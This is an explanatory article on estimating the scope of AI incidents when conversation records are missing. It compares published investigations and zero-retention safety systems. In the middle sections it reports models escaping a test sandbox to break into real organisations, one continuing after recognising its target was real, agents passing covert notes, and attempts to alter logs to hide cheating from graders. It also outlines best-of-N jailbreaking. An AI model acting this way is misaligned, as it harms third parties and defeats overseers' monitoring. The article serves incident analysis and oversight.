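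Their worst forecast for the newest model, GPT-5.4, was too low by a factor of 21. It was a forecast of how often the model would use the browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product, and estimated that without those differences no forecast would have been off by much more than a factor of 2.5. ZDR customers may well have different tools as well as different conversations, so a *k* of 5 could be too low for customers who run agents.

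Investigators can also set separate limits for the two unseen groups. If the expired traffic had at most twice the seen rate and the ZDR traffic had at most five times the seen rate, the upper bound is 0.336%. The table compares the results, ignoring sampling error for now.

| Assumption about the unseen 18 million requests | Overall rate | Harmful answers among 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate as the readable traffic | 0.12% | 36,000 |
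| Same rate within short chats and within long sessions | 0.183% | 54,900 |
| None | 0.048% to 60.048% | 14,400 to 18,014,400 |
| At most 3% concerned medicines | 0.048% to 1.848% | 14,400 to 554,400 |
| At most 5 times the seen rate | 0.048% to 0.408% | 14,400 to 122,400 |
| At most 2 times for expired, 5 times for ZDR | 0.048% to 0.336% | 14,400 to 100,800 |

In this table, stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible answers, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". The two single figures look the most precise, but they rest on the strongest assumptions.

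People who disagree about *k* can work out how large it would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the provider would warn every customer if the overall rate were above 1%. The rate would be that high only if the unseen rate were more than about 13 times the seen one. A reader who finds that implausible can accept a decision not to warn everyone, but a reader who knows that several ZDR customers run prescribing agents may not. *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions* (2013) recommends that economists similarly report how far the missing data would have to depart from "missing at random" before a conclusion failed.

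### Sampling error is a separate problem

The 0.12% rate in the readable traffic, which the calculations so far have treated as exact, is an estimate from only 12 cases in a random sample of 10,000. Another sample of that size might have contained 8 or 17. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.06% to 0.21%. Putting those limits into the formula with *k* = 5 widens the range for the overall rate from 0.048%–0.408% to about 0.025%–0.71%.

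Reporting the two ranges separately helps because they are narrowed in different ways. Reviewers can reduce sampling error by reading more requests. If they read 100,000 and found 120 harmful answers, the upper end would fall from 0.71% to about 0.49%. But if the rate they found stayed at 0.12%, reading more could not bring the upper end below 0.408%. To lower it further, they would need to recover some of the missing records or find a good reason for a smaller *k*.

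### When reviewers find no harmful outputs

If the reviewers had instead found no harmful answers in their 10,000, the rate in the readable traffic could still be above zero. Hanley and Lippman-Hand addressed this problem in medicine in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Their "rule of three" puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate at about 3/*n* when *n* cases contain no events. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to use it.

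The rule comes from a short calculation. If each answer has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in *n* independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/*n* for samples of more than about 30. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations with no catastrophic injury to a blood vessel. The results were compatible with risks ranging from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

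For 10,000 answers the limit is 0.03%, which would still allow up to 3,600 harmful answers among the 12 million readable ones. This limit doesn't cover the unseen traffic. To extend it with a multiplier, investigators have to multiply the 0.03%, because multiplying the observed rate of zero would still give zero. With *k* = 5, the upper limit for the overall rate is about 0.1%, or roughly 30,600 harmful answers. With no assumption about the unseen traffic, that upper limit is still just over 60%.

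The rule also requires the sampled answers to be independent. If half of them came from a single customer with the same system prompt, the sample would contain less information than its size suggests. The rule does not predict how many events the next batch will contain, and *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) criticises people who have treated three as a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in future data.

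To show with 95% confidence that a fault's rate in readable traffic is below one in a million, reviewers would have to examine 3 million answers and find no instances of it. Williams and colleagues used a stricter test when looking for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would notice a behaviour only if it occurred at least 10 times. With about 700,000 samples, they could expect to detect only behaviours with a rate of at least 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000.

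Reporting only the upper limit can also mislead. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that it is better to be candid than conservative and to use everything already known about the risk. For example, suppose reviewers had found no harmful answers in 1,000 from the previous version of the model. If the provider used the upper limit of 0.3% as that version's rate, the faulty version, at 0.12%, would look like an improvement.

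### How to word the result

Nobody has examined 60% of the responses in the original sample, so "The fault affected 0.12% of responses" would be a poor summary of it. "We found no harmful outputs among zero-retention customers" would be worse, because it would be true of any provider that had nothing to search. Mengesha and colleagues specifically warn against treating missing data as an absence of harm.

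They also accept "cannot estimate" as a valid finding, and advise analysts to abstain when the range that experts consider plausible spans more than a factor of 100. The range with no assumptions in this example spans a factor of more than 1,000. A provider that cannot defend any limit on the unseen rate should therefore report the minimum and decline to estimate the total. If it has good reasons for a limit of five, an honest incident report could say:

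The faulty version answered 30 million requests over 45 days. Reviewers could read only 12 million of them (40%), because another 12 million came from customers with zero data retention and 6 million had passed the 30-day deletion date. In a random sample of 10,000 readable requests, reviewers judged 12 answers harmful, a rate of 0.12% (95% confidence interval 0.06% to 0.21%). This suggests about 14,400 harmful answers in the readable traffic, with a plausible range of 7,400 to 25,000. If harmful answers were at most five times as common in the 18 million unreadable requests, the overall rate was between 0.05% and 0.41%, or between 0.02% and 0.71% after allowing for sampling error. The factor of five is a judgement based on what the company knows about the customers who sent those requests, which the surviving records are not enough to confirm. Without that assumption, the company cannot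 give a useful upper limit. These figures do not measure how many people acted on the harmful answers.

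## What could investigators see in published AI incidents?

AI companies have reconstructed events in their own tests in great detail because they kept full transcripts. They could say much less about faults that affected customers. The table compares five investigations from 2025 and 2026.

| Investigation | Onset to discovery | Records used and traffic covered | Main figures | Acknowledged blind spot |
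|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude infrastructure bugs, 2025 | About four weeks for the first bug | User reports, tests and request counts across three platforms | 0.8% of one model's requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Engineers had limited access to conversations |
| Claude Code faults, 2026 | Complaints from early March, last fix on 20 April | User reports, code and tests; no count of traffic | None for affected requests | Internal tests did not reproduce the faults at first |
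| ChatGPT mental health estimates, 2025 | No single onset | Live ChatGPT conversations | 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Rare conversations are hard to detect |
| Claude cybersecurity tests, 2026 | About three months | 141,006 internal test runs | Three incidents in six runs | No real-time monitoring of the logs |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Nine days until OpenAI made the connection | Both companies' logs and millions of internal model runs | 41 servers on which agents ran code | Staff missed the significance of earlier signals |

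### Counting misrouted requests without reading them

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three separate faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased the share. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

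A provider can calculate these percentages without reading any conversations, as long as it has a record of which server handled each request. If the record also identifies the account, the provider can count the affected users. Anthropic found that about 30% of users of Claude Code, its coding tool, had at least one misrouted message.

The difference between 0.8% of requests and 30% of users is less strange than it looks. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one error:

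1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30

The rate of misrouted requests rose during the month. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, which concentrated the misrouted messages among fewer people. An investigator who knew only the percentage of requests misrouted could not have worked out how many users the fault had affected.

The fault was also much rarer on other companies' platforms. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud. Extrapolating the 16% peak to Bedrock would have overestimated the peak there almost 90-fold.

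Anthropic gave dates and models for the other two faults, but no percentages. From 25 August, one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code. The other sometimes caused a model to miss the most probable next token. Investigators could use server records to identify the requests exposed to each fault, but not to count how many answers went wrong, because the errors appeared only some of the time.

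Anthropic would have needed the outputs to count the stray characters, although software could have searched them. The overlooked tokens would be harder to count even with the full text, because a less probable word can still make a sensible sentence. Rerunning a prompt would not show whether the fault had affected the original output, since the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced this fault on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution.

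Anthropic may still have held many of the affected conversations, but its engineers could not freely read them. Willison's blog post about the postmortem, *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that its privacy practice "prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs". The limits apply particularly to conversations that users have not reported as feedback.

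Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them to that day's change in routing. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September. In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. When Anthropic published its explanation on 17 September, a 30-day log would have reached back only to 18 August, so the text from the first 13 days of the routing fault would have been gone.

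### Finding a fault through users' reports

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude's answers had become worse, this time in Claude Code and two related products. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes of its own:

- On 4 March it reduced the amount of reasoning that the model did by default. It reversed this on 7 April.
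- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The changes affected different traffic at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the idle-session bug harder to find, and staff took more than a week to confirm its cause.

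The company says it could make the fixes because some users sent feedback from inside the tool and others posted reproducible examples online. Such reports can give engineers conversations that privacy controls would otherwise keep from them. But engineers can't tell from complaints alone how common a fault is.

Anthropic did not say how many requests or users were affected. For the idle-session bug, it could probably have calculated a maximum from metadata, since timestamps and software versions would show which sessions had met the conditions for the bug.

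Some customers may have had their own evidence. According to Rentier Digital's *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD filed an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions on 2 April, 21 days before Anthropic published its explanation. Anthropic had been looking into complaints since early March and introduced the third fault only after the audit, so the article's claim that AMD caught the problem first is at best partly right. An audit like this can show when one customer's results declined, but not how many other customers saw the same decline.

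### Estimating how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis

Routing records can't identify a conversation about suicide, so OpenAI had to analyse content to estimate how often such conversations occur. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company described how it wrote detailed guides to the signs of a crisis and to good and bad responses. Mental health experts reviewed its definitions. A detection system then flagged conversations in live traffic, which gave these initial estimates:

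| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Among 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

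OpenAI warns that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve. To catch more of the relevant conversations, its system must also flag more harmless ones. Because the signs are so rare, false alarms could make up a large part of the count, and OpenAI does not publish the system's error rates. Human review is also limited, since clinicians judging whether the model's responses were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

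These percentages measure signs of distress in users, not how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI reports bad responses as relative changes. It estimates that, in recent traffic, an updated version of GPT-5 gave 65% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards in challenging mental health conversations than the August 2025 version did. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can calculate the number of bad answers.

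OpenAI gives absolute scores for more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, where the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%. But it chose those conversations because models were likely to fail them, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

OpenAI also describes the traffic behind its estimates only as ChatGPT's, without saying whether it included temporary chats, deleted chats or business accounts. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, listed the kinds of traffic they left out of their study of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's estimates presumably exclude people who talk to a companion app that another company built on its API, even if the same model answers them.

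### Searching 141,006 test transcripts

Companies can see far more when a model runs in their own tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then checked its old cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had also reached the internet when it should not have been able to.

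*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the runs involved the same organisation.

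The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before the review. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so it could not have relied on complaints from them to prompt a search.

With a 30-day retention window, the April evidence would have expired by 30 May at the latest. On 23 July, the surviving transcripts would have gone back only to 23 June. Anthropic could search further back because it had kept its internal test transcripts. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data, so the review didn't depend on customers' conversations or their zero-data-retention contracts.

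The transcripts also helped to explain the models' behaviour by recording their reasoning, whereas network logs could have shown only that a test machine had contacted an outside system. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and their written reasoning showed that they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One model recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, while another stopped when it reached that conclusion.

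On this evidence, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to act as intended. That judgement depends partly on whether the models' written reasoning reflects what drove their actions. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which would have access to all the transcripts.

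Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. This rate comes from tests in which Anthropic had asked models to attack a target and had switched off its usual safeguards, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. It also counts only the runs the search found, and Anthropic gives no estimate of how many the search might have missed. People could not have read so many transcripts in the week before the company published its findings, so software presumably did most of the reading.

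Nearly all the records were available, but the problem was not discovered quickly. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It also says that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### Matching two companies' logs

Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done on its systems, but not which AI model was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, the company said that its own security monitoring had detected the intrusion. It then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline and identified the stolen credentials in hours, which the company said would usually take days.

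Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to a model it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An investigator may therefore have complete records and still need to find a tool that will process them.

OpenAI had other evidence of the intrusion. On 19 July, one of its security tools flagged unusual activity in its research network, but OpenAI did not yet know of any link to Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the AI agents had used during the intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server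 in its own investigation.

This was nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems. The two companies kept sharing information, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to a later 23-page account by Hugging Face.

Once OpenAI knew that its own models were involved, it could examine content that Hugging Face had never held. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and test runs. It found that agents had been leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant for software packages. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in these notes were among those 198. OpenAI could make this connection only because it had the text of the notes.

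OpenAI could easily have lost some of this evidence. When the server failed in early July, staff took it offline and preserved its storage before putting a rebuilt version into use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild cleared the agents' message board as a side effect. Without the preserved copy, investigators might have had to reconstruct the earlier notes from other logs. The published timeline goes back to 20 April, three months before OpenAI made the connection, so deleting records after 30 days would have removed much of the evidence for its early part.

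During the investigation, OpenAI found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the software that graded them. It says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. A successful attempt would be harder to observe, which is a good reason to store logs where the model can't reach them.

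Much of the delay occurred because people did not recognise what the records meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the server failure on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

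OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true of this incident, but the company improved its searches with the benefit of hindsight, so the claim is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour as quickly.

### Reports that do not mention ZDR

Three of the five investigations (the 2025 Claude bugs, the Claude Code faults and the ChatGPT estimates) concerned products that customers were using. None of the published accounts says whether its figures include ZDR customers, so readers can't conclude that the company examined all of its traffic.

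The effect of leaving out zero-data-retention (ZDR) traffic depends on how the company obtained each figure. Anthropic could have counted misrouted requests from ZDR customers, because it needed only to know which server had handled them. But if it had later searched stored answers for stray Thai characters, it would have missed any in answers to ZDR customers, which it had not stored. A report that included both figures could then give an accurate rate of misrouting for all customers but a rate of bad answers for only some of them.

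A company could avoid this confusion by stating the denominator of each percentage. "0.8% of requests" might mean 0.8% of all requests a model received or only of those whose records survived.

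## Can an incident be investigated if the provider does not hold the conversations?

A customer that keeps its conversations can investigate its own part of an incident, often in more detail than the provider could. The provider learns only what its monitoring software reports and what the customer agrees to share. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced systems that work this way, after a dispute over whether zero data retention (ZDR) was safe for the most capable models.

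### The dispute over ZDR in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos with extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The rule did not change retention for consumer apps, where Anthropic already kept conversations, or for its less capable models.

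Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each version had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 versions would have about a 95% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If an attacker makes 300 similar attempts and one works, a filter that checks each request separately could miss that one and would have no record of the other 299, which might have given the attacker away. Longer campaigns can be harder to spot because each step may look harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between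 sessions.

Many customers objected to the rule. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses generally understood the security argument, but many in regulated industries found it difficult to use a model that required data retention. A business that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models and keeps some of its questions secret, declined to run verified tests under the rule.

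OpenAI took the opposite position on 19 August, when it reaffirmed ZDR for its frontier models and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP). PSP looks for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that a few early customers were already testing it.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to customer pressure. Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, so the work had probably begun before OpenAI's preview.

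Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in late November. It was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. The June rule still applied to everyone else. In early December, Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* stated that its most capable models required 30-day retention unless the company had expressly authorised ZDR for an organisation, for example under EFS.

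OpenAI had planned to start rolling out PSP in September and to publish a white paper at the same time. By 23 November, its developer documentation listed ZDR with PSP as a data control and referred customers to a setup guide and a white paper. The documentation does not give the number of customers using it.

### What each system stores, and who can read it

The table compares Anthropic's June rule with EFS and three arrangements at OpenAI. The EFS row is for a customer that has turned on every EFS option.

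| Arrangement | Content in the store | Location | Who can read it | Normal deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 30-day rule | All prompts and outputs from covered models | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Software, and approved reviewers in some cases | After 30 days, unless flagged or subject to a legal duty |
| Anthropic: EFS | Prompts and outputs for monitoring | The customer's cloud account | Software and the customer's staff | No period in the announcement |
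| OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | Prompts and outputs for monitoring | Storage the customer controls | Software and the customer's staff | No period in the preview |
| OpenAI: Private Retention with PSP | Flagged content and a sample of requests | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | Software, and people only if the law requires it | 30 days is the general limit for abuse logs |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | Flagged content | OpenAI | Software and OpenAI's reviewers | No separate period in the documentation |

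Suppose the hospital group in the methotrexate example uses EFS. When a nurse asks the group's staff tool about a dose, the system transfers the prompt and the model's answer to storage in the group's own cloud account. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The group sets the access rules, logs who opens the data and encrypts it with its own keys.

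Automated software then scans a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the group's credentials. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The group's security team collects the report and looks up the conversations in its own storage.

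EFS has three parts that customers can turn on separately: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. An investigator told that a hospital "uses EFS" still needs to ask where the conversations are stored and whether anyone at Anthropic may read them. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment, so an investigator may need to contact Amazon or Google instead of Anthropic.

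Under ZDR with PSP, OpenAI's customers must also set up storage that they control. OpenAI says its systems examine related requests together and send the customer a full alert if they detect a risk. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees can send OpenAI the relevant conversations.

OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's ZDR for particular models after giving the customer written notice. It then has two alternatives. One, Private Retention (formerly Eyes Off), keeps content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. The general description implies that the logs could hold all of a customer's content, but a note on one of the eligible interfaces specifies that OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for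 automated review.

The documentation also leaves unclear who holds the keys to these logs. In its August preview, OpenAI described an option to store content on its own infrastructure under keys the customer controls, so that OpenAI staff could not decrypt it. The later documentation for Private Retention describes the logs only as encrypted.

Under Safety Retention, OpenAI keeps less text, but people can read it. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention when it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and review content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules. Its handling of the customer's other content doesn't change.

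Whether EFS counts as ZDR depends partly on how ZDR is defined. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) argued before the announcement that moving a mandatory copy to the customer's cloud is different from having no copy. That is a fair objection from a customer that wants no record to exist, but the copy is useful to an investigator, because under ordinary ZDR the hospital group's conversations might not exist anywhere.

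### Searching for a fault that nobody knew about

A classifier that runs when a request arrives can find only what its designers built it to detect. After an incident, investigators often need to search for something nobody had thought to look for. In the methotrexate case, they would need to search for answers that recommend taking the drug every day.

EFS and PSP would probably not raise an alert about these answers. Their published descriptions focus on misuse and on agents that exceed their instructions, and a nurse's question about an arthritis drug involves neither. The hospital group could have received hundreds of wrong answers without a single Safety Case, so the lack of alerts would not be evidence that the group was unaffected.

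Anthropic keeps classifier results even under ordinary ZDR, but these have the same limitation, because a label such as "medical" does not show which dose the model gave.

A new search is possible only if the text still exists. If the hospital group had stored its conversations under EFS, its own staff could have searched them for "methotrexate" as soon as they heard about the poisoned patient. If it had used ordinary ZDR, turning on Anthropic's 30-day retention that day would not have recovered the earlier conversations, because the change applies only to new requests.

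The provider might also be able to run the search. Its software already reads the customer's stored text to look for misuse, so engineers could in principle add a check for wrong doses of methotrexate. But neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's preview describes using the system to investigate a fault in the model, and a hospital might not have agreed to that use. The provider would be wise to reach an agreement with its customers before an incident, since stored text may expire while their lawyers discuss the terms.

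Another difficulty is that software has to decrypt the text to analyse it, even if no person may read the result. Confidential computing can protect the text during analysis: the processor isolates a program's memory so that the machine's operators cannot read it. With a related technique, remote attestation, the processor provides signed evidence of exactly which program is running. A customer can check this evidence before its system releases the decryption key.

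In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, proposes these techniques for monitoring AI without routine human access and lists incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges. These two challenges are connected because a search that engineers write after an incident is itself a software update. If customers had to approve each new version, the provider could not quietly widen its monitoring, but an urgent search might have to wait for dozens of approvals.

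### Five tasks for an investigator

The next table applies five tasks to the methotrexate fault, assuming that the text has not expired. The companies' descriptions concentrate on misuse, so many of the answers are inferences from them.

| Task | Anthropic keeps everything for 30 days | Customer keeps the text (EFS or ZDR with PSP) | Private Retention | Safety Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the wrong answers | Probably | By adding up customers' own counts | Perhaps, from the sample | No, because filters would miss most of them |
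| Run a new search on old traffic | Probably | The customer can | Software might, but staff could not check the results | Only on flagged content |
| Link accounts | Yes | Within one customer, and perhaps between customers | Perhaps | Only from flagged content |
| Read one conversation | Approved reviewers may | The customer can, and may share it | Only if the law requires it | Only if flagged |
| Warn patients | Through the customer | The customer can | Through the customer | Through the customer |

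#### Counting the wrong answers

In the earlier counting example, the provider could read 12 million of the 30 million requests sent over 45 days. ZDR customers had sent another 12 million, so they could contribute records of up to that many.

Now suppose that every ZDR customer had kept its conversations in its own storage for 30 days. Together they would still hold 8 million requests on day 45. If the customers with half of this text searched it and reported their results, investigators would have evidence about 16 million requests instead of 12 million:

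(12 + 4)/30 = 0.53, or 53%

If these customers found the same rate as the provider's reviewers, 0.12%, the minimum would rise from about 14,400 to 19,200 harmful answers. The upper limit would fall as well. Assuming, as before, that the rate in the unseen traffic was at most five times the seen rate, the highest possible overall rate would be:

0.53 × 0.12% + 0.47 × 5 × 0.12% ≈ 0.34%

When investigators had no help from ZDR customers, the examined share was 0.41%. If every customer had helped, it would have been 67%, and only expired requests would have been missing.

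The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the customers that reply are probably not a random sample. A hospital can safely report that it found no wrong answers, but it may consult its lawyers first if it found a hundred. The customers that stay silent could have a much higher rate of wrong answers than those that reply, so a multiplier of five might be too low.

Customers might also count differently. One hospital could include every answer that mentioned a daily dose, while another included only those that reached a patient. The provider could reduce this problem by sending every customer the same search program and definition of a wrong answer, then asking how many requests they searched and how many answers were wrong.

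*Private Retention* describes another possible way to count harmful answers, using OpenAI's sample. Suppose a provider had kept a random 1% of the 8 million unexpired requests from zero-retention customers. At a rate of 0.12%, those 80,000 requests would have produced about 96 harmful answers. New software could look for those answers without anyone reading the conversations.

The software's results would be hard to check, and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would add about 80 false cases to the 96. Staff could measure that rate on other customers' readable conversations and subtract the expected false alarms. This would work only if the software raised false alarms at the same rate on hospital conversations, and nobody could read those to check. OpenAI also doesn't document the sample's size or how it selects the sample, so the sample may not be random.

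#### Linking accounts

Investigating the methotrexate fault would not require much linking of accounts, because the provider could use metadata to identify every account that used the faulty version. Linking matters more for deliberate attacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example of conversations that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

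If all these conversations came from one customer, software could compare them in that customer's storage. But an attacker who used credentials stolen from a bank and a hospital would leave part of the evidence with each. Anthropic says effective detection requires comparing activity across accounts, but does not explain in its announcement whether EFS compares the stored text of different customers. The comparison would be even harder if the bank used Amazon Bedrock and the hospital bought access directly from Anthropic, because Amazon keeps Bedrock's monitoring data in its own environment.

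The provider may still have metadata from both accounts, including the times and number of requests. Two alerts in the same category on the same night would be a reason to contact both customers, but would not establish that the same person was responsible.

#### Reading one conversation

An alert's category and severity may not be enough to distinguish an attack from legitimate work. A security company testing its own systems could produce the same "serious cyber" alert as a criminal. OpenAI would have to decide what to do about the account without reading the conversation, unless the security company chose to share it.

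Under the June rule, someone at Anthropic could have read the conversation. Staff cannot see retained conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Each time they do, Anthropic records it in a log they cannot change. Anthropic can therefore check for itself whether an alert was a mistake, but a conversation about methotrexate would not be flagged for a reviewer.

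EFS gives this work to the customer. Anthropic accepts that a human reviewer can confirm real misuse and rule out false alarms, but many customers told it that the reviewer had to be one of their own employees. A hospital pharmacist may also be better than a provider's reviewer at recognising a dangerous answer about a dose.

#### Warning the people at risk

The customer is usually best placed to warn people, whoever stores the conversations, because the provider may know only the customer's account. Because the hospital group stores the conversations itself, it can match them directly to its medical records.

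The group must first know what to look for, so a useful warning from the provider would name the drug, describe the mistake and give the dates between which it could have occurred. The warning should also ask customers to immediately stop deleting stored conversations, because a hold on the provider's systems might not stop deletion in the customers' cloud accounts.

### Summaries of conversations

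Providers can also study how people use a model by having software summarise conversations. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) is an early example. A Claude model first extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic. Clio then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and description for each group, leaving out private details. Staff can browse the groups without routinely reading the conversations in them. To protect individuals further, Clio leaves out groups with too few people or conversations.

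Clio can reveal patterns that nobody specified in advance. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam to influence search engines, even though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. The company later cited similar detection as a reason for requiring retention.

A summary would be less useful for the methotrexate fault. A group called "questions about medicine doses" would contain both correct and dangerous answers. Staff could have the model search the conversations again for those that recommended a daily dose, but only before the text expired. After that, they could not divide the old groups differently. If there were only a few wrong answers, the minimum group size might hide them altogether. Anthropic also excluded some customers from Clio, including organisations with zero-retention agreements.

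In 2025 Anthropic described a method for monitoring models that operate a computer. Software summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries, and reviewers can use the result to look for harm that is visible only across many interactions.

*Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, applies differential privacy to summaries of chatbot use. It adds enough random noise that the published result is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data was included. This sets a mathematical limit on what a summary can reveal about that person, while Clio relies largely on models following instructions to omit private details. The noise also makes small groups harder to detect, so investigators could miss a rare fault.

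### Confidentiality and dependence on customers

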